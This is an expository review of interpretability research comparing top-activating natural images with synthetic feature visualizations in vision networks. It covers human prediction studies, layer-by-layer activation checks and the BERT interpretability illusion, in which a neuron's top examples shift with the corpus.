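# How reliable top-activating natural images are on out-of-distribution inputs

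## Two ways to find the images that excite a unit most

Top-activating natural images are the real photographs in a collection that most strongly activate one part of a neural network. Researchers gather them to learn what that part does, because nobody designs it by hand; the network learns it from training examples. The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording cells in its visual cortex, and they found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and at certain angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) takes that experiment as the model for work on artificial networks. Researchers can run far more pictures through an artificial network than anyone could show a cat. They can also compute an exciting image from the network's own wiring, which Hubel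 and Wiesel could not do.

### Units, activations and features

ResNet-18 is a common image classifier. The version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the output of the one before. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each class, such as "Siberian husky", "dogsled" or "aircraft carrier". The class with the highest score is the network's guess.

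A unit is a single neuron or channel in such a network. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and (in the usual design) replaces a negative result with zero. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, producing a map of numbers that researchers reduce to one by taking the average or the maximum. That single number is the unit's activation on the image. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022), a framework for comparing units by the inputs that excite them, treats a unit as a function $f$ from images to real numbers, covering the entire computation from the pixels to the unit's output. By this definition the husky score is also a unit, and a convenient one because, unlike units in the middle layers, it was trained for a known purpose.

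A feature is whatever a unit responds to, such as a curve, fur, a wheel or huskies, but it need not belong to one unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Like a unit, a direction yields one number per image. Researchers in this field use these terms loosely, and Nguyen and colleagues treat "neuron", "unit" and "feature" as interchangeable.

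Activation maximisation means finding the inputs that give a unit or feature its highest activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in S} f(x)$$

Here "arg max" means the image at which the maximum occurs, not the maximum value. The two methods differ in their choice of $S$, the set of candidate images. If $S$ is a finite collection of photographs, the result is a top-activating natural image. If $S$ is every image that the pixel grid can hold, the result is a synthetic image, known as a feature visualization.

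### Searching a dataset

Researchers search a collection of images called the probe dataset. They run every image through the network, record $f(x)$, sort the images from highest to lowest, and keep the first $k$. Nguyen and colleagues describe keeping the top nine as common practice. Some researchers rank crops instead of whole photographs, so that the part that excites the unit fills the frame, and keep at most one crop per photograph.

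This search is exact. It needs no starting point, cannot get stuck at a local maximum, and always finds the image in the set that excites the unit most. Adding photographs to the set can't lower the maximum, but one of them may excite the unit more than the current top image does.

Bykov and colleagues plotted the husky score over ImageNet's validation images, which the network had not seen in training. The photograph with the highest score belongs to the "dogsled" class. This is understandable, because dogsled pictures show several dogs at once and the husky score is extremely high on such pictures. But a reader who saw only that photograph could not tell whether the unit responds to huskies, groups of dogs, harness or snow. Snow is plausible because Bykov and colleagues also saw high husky scores on images with snowy backgrounds. They flag a potential spurious correlation, a pattern that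 accompanies the class in the training data without being part of it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with a photograph of a bird on a branch, from which a reader cannot tell whether the bird or the branch made the unit fire.

Bykov and colleagues therefore collect many winners from separate contests. They split the dataset into $n$ blocks $D_1, \dots, D_n$ of $d$ images each and keep the most activating image in every block:

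$$s_t = \arg\max_{x \in D_t} f(x), \qquad t = 1, \dots, n$$

They call the results natural activation-maximisation signals and call $d$ the depth. If a single block contains the whole dataset, the result is the ordinary top image. They used 100 blocks of 500 images for the husky score and four other outputs of ResNet-18.

The blocks serve a statistical purpose. Suppose the images are independent draws from one distribution, and let $F(a)$ be the share of images with activation no higher than $a$. The maximum of a block is no higher than $a$ only if all $d$ images are, which has probability $F(a)^d$. The winners are then independent samples from the distribution of the largest of $d$ draws, an extreme-value distribution, so their average and spread are meaningful. With $d = 500$, the typical winner is at about the top 0.14 per cent of images, where $F(a)^{500} = 1/2$, and the weakest of the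 hundred winners should still be near the top one per cent. The nine highest of the same 50,000 images are all in the top 0.018 per cent. The blocks therefore include images with slightly lower activations and add variety, but they drop a very exciting image whenever a better one is in the same block. The calculation also depends on shuffling, because in a dataset sorted by class the huskies would mainly be compared with each other.

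### Computing an image by optimisation

With every possible image as a candidate, nobody can try them all, so the search has to climb. For any image $x$, the same calculus that trains the network also yields the gradient of $f$: how much the activation would rise or fall for a small change in each pixel. The program starts from random noise, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

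$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

This method keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image to increase the unit's activation, whereas training changes the weights. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009. A dataset search always finds the image in the dataset that excites the unit most, but this method can stop at a local maximum. Nguyen and colleagues report, however, that different random starts often lead to similar images.

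In this bare form, the method produces unrecognizable images. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an older classifier. The network labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees high-frequency noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) set out the most widely copied recipe in *Feature Visualization*. They trace much of the noise to the operations that shrink the image between layers, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but add that nobody fully understands the noise.

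Every usable method restrains the climb in some way. One restraint is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ from the objective:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( f(x) - R(x) \right)$$

A common penalty is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle, but also legitimate sharp edges. Another penalises large pixel values. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step also discourages patterns that excite the unit only in one exact alignment.

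The program can also change what it adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, and the Fourier coefficients record the strength and position of each wave. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, give the loop for a program that adjusts these coefficients, $z$, in place of pixels:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \eta \, \nabla_{z_i} f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_i))\big)$$

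The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns coefficients into pixels, $\tau$ is a random transformation sampled at each step, and $\eta$ is the step size. Optimizing Fourier coefficients instead of pixels does not move the local maxima, but it affects which one gradient ascent reaches, and in practice the images have less noise.

The settings in *Feature Visualization* illustrate the tuning involved. The program takes 2,560 steps in Fourier coordinates, with colours rescaled so that they no longer vary together. At each step it pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. For a class output, the program can maximise either the raw score or the probability computed from all 1,000 scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images from the raw score.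 The probability of "husky" can rise just because the scores for other classes fall. The choice also matters for natural images, since a dogsled photograph may have a high husky score but a low husky probability because its dogsled score is even higher.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that Fourier-based methods still gave repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on large modern networks. Their own method adjusts the image so that the distribution of activations in earlier layers matches that of a set of real reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For units in the middle of the network, the reference images are the top-activating crops from a dataset.

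That makes the two methods harder to separate, though they were never sharply distinct. *Feature Visualization* places both on one scale of regularisation, with unconstrained optimisation at one end and dataset search at the other. If $R(x)$ is zero for photographs in the probe dataset and infinite for everything else, the regularised maximum is the top-activating natural image. Toward the dataset end, the images look more realistic and are closer to what the network receives in practice, but misleading correlations in the data, such as huskies with snow, return. Bykov and colleagues favour synthetic images when the training data are unavailable, but accept that natural images are generally easier to understand.

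### Units with more than one meaning

The results of both methods are easiest to interpret when a unit responds to one kind of thing, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues discuss the standard example, a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If cat faces excite such a unit slightly more than cars do, all nine of its top images may show cats. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over many neurons.

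A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to pull the mixture apart. It takes the list $h$ of a layer's activations, converts it into a much longer list $z$, and rebuilds $h$ from $z$. In the form that *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives,

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b$$

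where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) trains its autoencoder to minimise $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero on any given image, in the hope that each entry will stand for one concept.

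Each entry of $z$ is also a number that depends on the image, so it can serve as $f$, and both methods apply unchanged. *SALVE* (2025) synthesises images for such entries by gradient ascent, with total variation and pixel-size penalties and random transformations. Dataset search is the usual choice, however. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, most existing explanation methods only display the top-activating images or image patches. Often a model that handles both images and text is then used to write a feature description, a short text that states what the feature responds to, from those images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes a replacement for this practice. Activating images can also be used to judge whether a feature has a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language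 Models* (2025) scores an entry by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. A feature that responds to both cars and cats would therefore score well on a dataset without cars.

### Out of which distribution?

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as out-of-distribution when their joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. It distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, from semantic shift, in which that relation changes. For a unit in a trained network, the activation takes the place of the label, and the frozen weights determine it for every image, so only the distribution of images can change. But "out-of-distribution" is defined relative to a reference set, and work on top-activating images offers more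 than one candidate.

The probe dataset may differ from the training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, a study of methods that explain networks through labelled concepts, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers typically probe a network with a dataset other than its training set, because they pick whichever datasets have the right labels. They probed a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes from the Places365 dataset, using two other datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images, so a unit that responds to dogs has far more chances to do so on Pascal. Outsiders cannot measure the mismatch when a company does not release its training data.

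A network may be used on inputs that differ from the probe dataset, even if that dataset matches the training data well. The husky score's top images are ImageNet photographs, so they don't show how the unit behaves on thermal-camera footage or children's drawings. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared probe datasets and concluded that the explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset.

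A synthetic image may also be unlike any natural image. To test this, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, fed feature visualizations of Inception-V1's class outputs back through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, so in these layers a visualization for "cat" resembled cat photographs about as little as a picture of a pizza does. Similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues grant that differences would be acceptable in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch persists into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where it is harder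 to excuse. The experiment tested only visualizations of one network's final layer, made with one method, so it does not show that every synthetic image has this fault.

Top-activating natural images can still have the first two mismatches, but not the last, because they are photographs. Researchers rely on this when they use such images to check a feature visualization or to detect an altered one.

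## The case for natural images as a check

Checking feature visualizations against photographs makes sense only if the photographs are more trustworthy, and two findings suggest they are. People who study a unit's top-activating natural images predict its response to other photographs better than people who study its feature visualizations. Inside the network, a visualization also produces activations that are mostly unlike those of the photographs it is meant to explain.

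### Picking the more exciting photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of how well people can predict activations in the middle of a network, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used channels of Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one from the top of a channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In some trials, the participant also saw reference images that strongly activated the channel and others that activated it as little as possible. These were either synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The remaining trials had no reference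 images.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with natural reference images (plus or minus 2, two standard errors), 82 per cent with synthetic ones (plus or minus 4), and close to chance with none. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images and were very confident far more often. Borowski and colleagues had included the natural images only as a baseline for the synthetic ones, and were surprised that the natural images helped more.

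Ten people is a small sample, but a second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 91 per cent with natural images against 72. Participants who knew convolutional networks well did no better than lay people, and both groups did better with photographs. Natural images also did better when participants saw one strongly activating image instead of nine (73 per cent against 64), and when the weakly activating images were missing. In the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues also compared random channels with ones that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had singled out as easy to interpret, adding their own picks for two layers missing from that selection. Results for the two sets were much the same.

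The test images were also photographs, which could be seen as unfair to synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. They add that advocates of synthetic images claim these show more precisely what a unit responds to because they don't have to look like natural photographs. If so, the added precision should have helped participants, but it didn't. This defence of the test seems right, but it doesn't explain why photographs helped more. Part of the reason may be that people find it easier to compare a photograph with another photograph.

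### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

The first task could not measure one supposed advantage of synthetic images, which is that optimisation draws only what drives the unit. A unit's top photographs may not reveal whether it responds to a dog's eyes or a dog's face, because the eyes nearly always appear with the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, largely the same group as before, tested this advantage in 2021 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that a person who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the response.

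They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square of uniform colour over one region. In one copy the square sat where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and had to say which copy activated the unit more. There were five conditions, each with 50 crowd workers:

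- nine synthetic images
- nine top-activating natural images
- a mixture of five natural and four synthetic images
- natural images blurred everywhere except at the most important patch
- no reference images

Two of the researchers also took the whole test to estimate how well an engaged expert could do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

| Reference images | Two photographs (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | Two covered copies, crowd workers | Two covered copies, two experts |
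|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 92 | 67 | 73 |
| Synthetic | 82 | 67 | 69 |
| Mixed | not tested | 67 | 68 |
| Blurred natural | not tested | 66 | 70 |
| None | close to 50 | 60 | 62 |

Natural images lost their lead among the crowd workers, and only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the rest. The different setting does not explain this, because natural images again did better when the researchers repeated the earlier two-photograph task with crowd workers.

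Photographs helped people as much as synthetic images did on the task where synthetic images should have done better, which is some support for using photographs. But neither kind helped much. Reference images raised people's accuracy by only about seven percentage points over having none, and a rule that ignores the unit and always picks the copy with the main object uncovered is right 63 per cent of the time. Nine photographs or nine visualizations are therefore weak evidence of whether a unit responds to the eye or the face.

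Participants who saw natural images agreed with each other more than those who saw synthetic images. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the synthetic group, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that familiarity with natural images leads people to draw on the same information. Consistent readings are useful in a check, though people can agree on a wrong answer.

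### Later tests, with and without people

Both early studies used a single network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Participants answered about 80 per cent correctly with natural images, and did worse with synthetic images in every network on which the two were compared. One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. Some researchers had expected such training to yield better visualizations, and it did, but photographs were still far more helpful.

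The same study found a serious weakness in top-activating photographs. In the standard task, the test photographs come from the very ends of the unit's range. For two networks, the researchers kept the reference images the same but made the task harder by drawing test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations, and later from the 95th and 85th. Even the first step cut accuracy sharply with natural images and brought it close to chance with synthetic ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, which suggests the drop did not occur because units respond to one thing at their extreme and another just below it. Top-activating photographs therefore give a fair idea of the other photographs at the extreme, but a much poorer one of photographs that activate the unit strongly without reaching the extreme, even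 within the same dataset.

Accuracy in the standard task also overstates what people learn from the top images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the maximally activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50 per cent, but participants scored 60.0 per cent on a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They could still use the minimally activating images to work out what the unit does not respond to, and choose by elimination. The 83 per cent that the 2023 study reported for ResNet-50 is therefore only 23 points above the proper baseline.

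Elimination might well be easier with natural images, which would inflate their advantage over synthetic images. But Borowski and colleagues found an advantage even when participants saw no minimally activating images, so its existence is more certain than its size.

Colin and colleagues later dropped the forced choice. Participants first saw a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps of where a sparse autoencoder feature responds in each. They then either clicked where they thought the feature was active in a new image or described the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the typical clicking score ranged from 71 to 86 across six vision transformers. Because everyone saw both kinds of image, the experiment cannot show which kind helped. DINOv2's features drew the most confident descriptions of the six but had the lowest clicking score, so the greater confidence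 of people who saw photographs in the 2020 study should carry little weight.

An automated version of the two-photograph task makes it clearer what the task measures. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program that scores how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of a test image $q$ to a set of reference images $E$. With $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the strongly and weakly activating test images, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the two sets of references, the predicted chance of a correct answer is

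$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant tuned on a small share of the human data. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks per unit. It correlates at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, when noise in the human data would hold even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers also used it to pick out units in advance that people should find very easy or very hard, and 236 new participants bore the predictions out.

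Using a program instead of paid human raters made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. With natural reference images, the networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, which broadly supports the usefulness of top-activating photographs. But the program only compares how pictures look and has no access to the network's workings. Because it matches human scores so closely, a high human score may mean little more than that the photographs that most activate a unit look alike.

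The early results also concern one method of making synthetic images, and newer methods may do better. Görgün and colleagues asked people to rate how well visualizations of a unit inside the network reflected photographs that highly activate it, and the new method received higher ratings than earlier ones. Because the photographs were the standard, the study cannot show whether synthetic images now work as well as photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an occlusion experiment on a newer method, MACO, with units from the output layers of three networks. The experiment compared two versions of MACO with the older method and with no images, but not with natural reference images. Neither study repeated the 2020 comparison with better synthetic images.

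Borowski and colleagues took both their natural reference images and their test photographs from ImageNet, as did the 2021 and 2023 studies and the automated one. This is a more important gap for anyone who wants to use photographs as a check on unfamiliar data. Suppose all the top photographs for a unit show a husky in snow, and a participant wrongly concludes that the unit responds to snow. The strongly activating test photograph comes from the same collection and probably also shows a husky in snow, so the participant gets the answer right. Only a husky on a beach, or snow with no dog in it, would expose the mistake. The 92 per cent therefore measures how well participants can use some extreme ImageNet photographs to predict others, and it is unclear how accurate they would be with test photographs from another source.

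### Comparing activations layer by layer

The second line of evidence needs no participants. Geirhos and colleagues start from the idea that if a visualization explains how a network handles cat photographs, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs on its way through the layers. They chose the class outputs of Inception-V1 for their test because nobody disputes what those units are for. The procedure runs as follows:

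1. Pick ten classes at random, make ten visualizations of each class output, and collect validation photographs, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
2. Run every image through the network and record all the activations in each layer. In the largest layer that is a list of 802,816 numbers.
3. For a pair of images, replace the activations in each list with their ranks and correlate the ranks. This is the Spearman correlation. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
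4. Average this over pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs made up of a photograph and a visualization of its class.

Comparing every possible pair would have taken about eighteen hundred years of computing, so they used a sample. The raw correlations differ from layer to layer, and the last step is to put them on a common scale. Writing $\bar\rho$ for the average correlation in a layer,

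$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar\rho_{\text{photo, visualization}} - \bar\rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\bar\rho_{\text{same class}} - \bar\rho_{\text{different classes}}}$$

As noted earlier, these scores stay near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and then rise. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation also gave the same result. The late rise does not prove that the network processes the two images in the same way, because optimisation pushes the image towards a high class score, so some agreement close to the output is to be expected.

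Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualizations fail only because they are out-of-distribution by recomputing the two baselines on two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is different enough that standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15 points of accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. If unfamiliarity were the cause, same-class photographs from NINCO should also have had little in common inside the network. But in all except the last few layers, they were much more alike than ImageNet photographs were to visualizations. Either distribution shift is not the explanation, or visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

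This is probably the best evidence that real photographs remain somewhat useful on unfamiliar data, though it is indirect. It shows that the network treats two photographs of the same unfamiliar thing alike, but not that a unit which responds to huskies on ImageNet responds to the same thing on NINCO.

Geirhos and colleagues say that top-activating natural images would pass the check by definition, because they are natural images and the network processes them like other natural images. This is sound for photographs in general, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. A top-activating photograph may not even belong to the expected class. For example, the picture with the highest husky score shows a dogsled, and we can't tell from the definition how closely its activations would match those of ordinary husky photographs.

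An image that passes the check can still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs show every cow on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass but mislead the viewer about the unit, as would a real photograph of the same scene. The check can show that an image is a poor guide to how the network handles photographs, but not what in the image the unit responds to.

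Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people in the human experiments learned less from visualizations because the network processes them so differently from photographs. This is plausible but untested, since their check covered class outputs, while Borowski and colleagues asked people about channels in the middle of the network.

### How easily a program can separate the two

Synthetic images are also easy to recognise from their pixels alone. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier with six convolutional layers to distinguish about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs from 472,500 synthetic images, which included stages of the optimisation from near-noise to the finished picture. On held-out images, the classifier was right for 99.66 per cent of photographs and 99.31 per cent of synthetic images, or 99.49 per cent overall. The held-out synthetic images were visualizations of units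 not used in training.

The classifier also worked on visualizations made with other settings. Its accuracy stayed the same when the researchers switched off all the random shifts, rotations and changes of scale that the optimisation normally applies, which gives substantially different pictures. Without retraining, it still reached 99.19 per cent on visualizations from a different network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

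An image can be easy to tell from a photograph and still be accurate, as a line drawing of a husky may be. But the result does show that a network can contain a part that reacts to visualizations in one way and to photographs in another, and Geirhos and colleagues built the classifier to make altered visualizations in this way. Someone who looks only at the synthetic image cannot notice this. Comparing it with photographs that activate the same unit at least gives the viewer a chance to see a mismatch.

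### Using the two together

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualizations for exploration, where a striking picture can suggest what a unit might respond to, but advise against using them to confirm such a guess. They also recommend running the layer-by-layer check on any new visualization method and always combining visualizations with other methods, including dataset samples.

On the evidence so far, this is reasonable advice, at least when the dataset resembles the inputs that matter. If a visualization seems to show feathers and the top photographs are all of birds, the photographs support an interpretation they could have contradicted. If the photographs show dogs, a polysemantic unit is as likely an explanation as a faulty visualization. Geirhos and colleagues do not treat agreement as proof. Their impossibility theorems also apply to top-activating photographs, and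 they warn that someone with access to the model can manipulate those as well.

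## The case that top examples describe the dataset

The studies that favour photographs as a check took nearly all their reference and test images from ImageNet, so they could not show whether a unit's top images would suggest the same thing in another collection. The best-known evidence that they might suggest something else comes from text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model, whose top sentences shared an obvious theme in one collection and an equally obvious but unrelated theme in another. If the same happens with images, a unit's top photographs may be better evidence about the probe dataset than about the network.

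### One neuron, three readings

BERT's last layer produces a list of 768 numbers for each piece of a sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept one list per sentence, the one for a marker that stands at the start of every input, which is a standard way to represent the whole sentence. Each of the 768 numbers is the activation of one neuron. They used the model as it was, with no further training, on 624,712 sentences from four collections, or corpora:

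- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 entries from a random subset of English Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

The search works as it does for photographs. If $e(s)$ is the list for sentence $s$, its activation along a direction $v$ is

$$f(s) = \langle e(s), v \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a single neuron, $v$ has a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. Any other $v$ mixes several neurons.

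The main example is neuron 221. Among the Quora questions, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A researcher who saw only these could reasonably conclude that the neuron detects song titles, or questions of that form. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as stadium talks at Everton football club in 2006, a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, or a new record contract for Queen in 2010. In the novels, the top sentences described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. All three searches used the same model, but each suggests a convincing interpretation of the neuron that doesn't fit the other two corpora.

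### Patterns in random directions

A single neuron could be an exception, so Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a blind annotation study. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time and noted whether they had a pattern, meaning any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or length. The ten were either the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random. Two annotators judged each set.

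| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The low figure for random sentences shows that annotators were not finding patterns in everything. The patterns in top sentences were also stronger, covering almost seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random sets where annotators found a pattern.

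The result for random directions is a more serious problem for the usual reasoning. Researchers hope that a neuron is a meaningful part of the network, and they take a clear theme in its top examples as a sign that it is. They have no similar reason to expect a random direction to be meaningful, yet the top sentences for random directions had a theme just as often. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that in this setting researchers cannot use a convincing description to tell a neuron from a random direction.

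The survey also notes that the original study gives no confidence intervals. The 95 per cent intervals calculated from the counts are roughly 61 to 91 per cent for neurons, 66 to 91 for random directions and 5 to 31 for random sentences. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between top sentences and random sentences, but neurons and random directions could still differ by ten points or more without the study detecting it.

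Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, rather than the one expected of a neuron with a single stable meaning. This average counts the patterns left after Bolukbasi and colleagues merged those that meant the same thing.

As with the two-photograph task, a prediction test within one corpus would not reveal the problem. Someone who believes that neuron 221 detects questions about songs would probably do well at picking which of two Quora questions activates it more.

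### Why each corpus gives its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. They trained a linear classifier to identify which corpus a sentence came from using the 768 numbers, and its accuracy was high. The corpora therefore occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences farthest along any direction come from a different region in each corpus.

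That explains why the patterns differ. To explain why they appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues point to local coherence, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences at the far end of a direction are often close neighbours in the full space, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. To test this, the researchers compared each top sentence's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours with the similarities among the top sentences. The two overlapped more where annotators had found a pattern than where they had not (average scores of 0.026 and 0.010, p = 0.0004). Within single corpora, the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level only for Quora and the novels. A concept that really does run along the direction could also produce this overlap, but it can't explain directions whose apparent meaning changes with the corpus.

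The illusion does not seem to come from a few odd sentences, because it persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most isolated 1 per cent of sentences, and again after they removed 10 per cent. Before the removal, the most isolated 1 per cent in the Quora corpus filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons.

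The remaining source is the annotators. The six of them reported between just over 0.5 and 1.6 patterns per set. This variation makes the exact percentages less certain, but it cannot explain the gap in the table, because the same people judged the random sentences without knowing they were random.

### Concepts that hold in one corpus or in all

None of this means that BERT's directions are meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the model could represent a concept such as mathematics:

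- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, and no single line through the space leads steadily towards them.

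Top sentences can look equally convincing in all three cases. Separating global from dataset-level concepts requires the whole range of activations, so Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted a corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups and counted how often a given word, or token, occurred in each. If the count rises or falls steadily across the groups, the word is associated with the neuron's direction in that corpus. Five counts can fall in $5! = 120$ orders, only two of which are steady, so the chance of a steady trend arising at random is $2/120$, or 1.7 per cent.

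They applied this to the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. In a single corpus, between 22.7 and 29.6 per cent of the neuron-token pairs were steady, far more than expected by chance, but only 1.9 per cent were steady in all four. So only about one in fourteen of the associations that a researcher would find in one corpus was steady in all of them.

The 1.9 per cent is still too large to be chance. If steadiness in one corpus were unrelated to steadiness in another, the expected rate would be about 0.5 per cent, the product of the four single-corpus rates. So BERT does have some global directions. The tokens that were steady most often were mainly quotation marks, pronouns and common verbs, such as "can", "is" and "are". These are very different from the vivid themes that annotators found in the top sentences.

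The study is limited as evidence about vision. It examined the last layer of one language model, with only an informal look at two earlier layers, and represented each sentence as a single vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for similar illusions with images.

### The same network on two image datasets

The nearest equivalent in vision comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who probed one scene classifier with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. One of the methods they tested was NetDissect, which names a unit after the labelled thing that its activity overlaps best. It needs images in which people have outlined the objects. NetDissect marks the places where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent for the dataset, then compares the marked area $M$ with the outlined area $L_c$ for each concept $c$, summed over all images:

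$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{|M \cap L_c|}{|M \cup L_c|}$$

The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap, and the usual threshold for a label is 0.04. NetDissect uses only the strongest responses, so it is close to an automated way of inspecting the top images.

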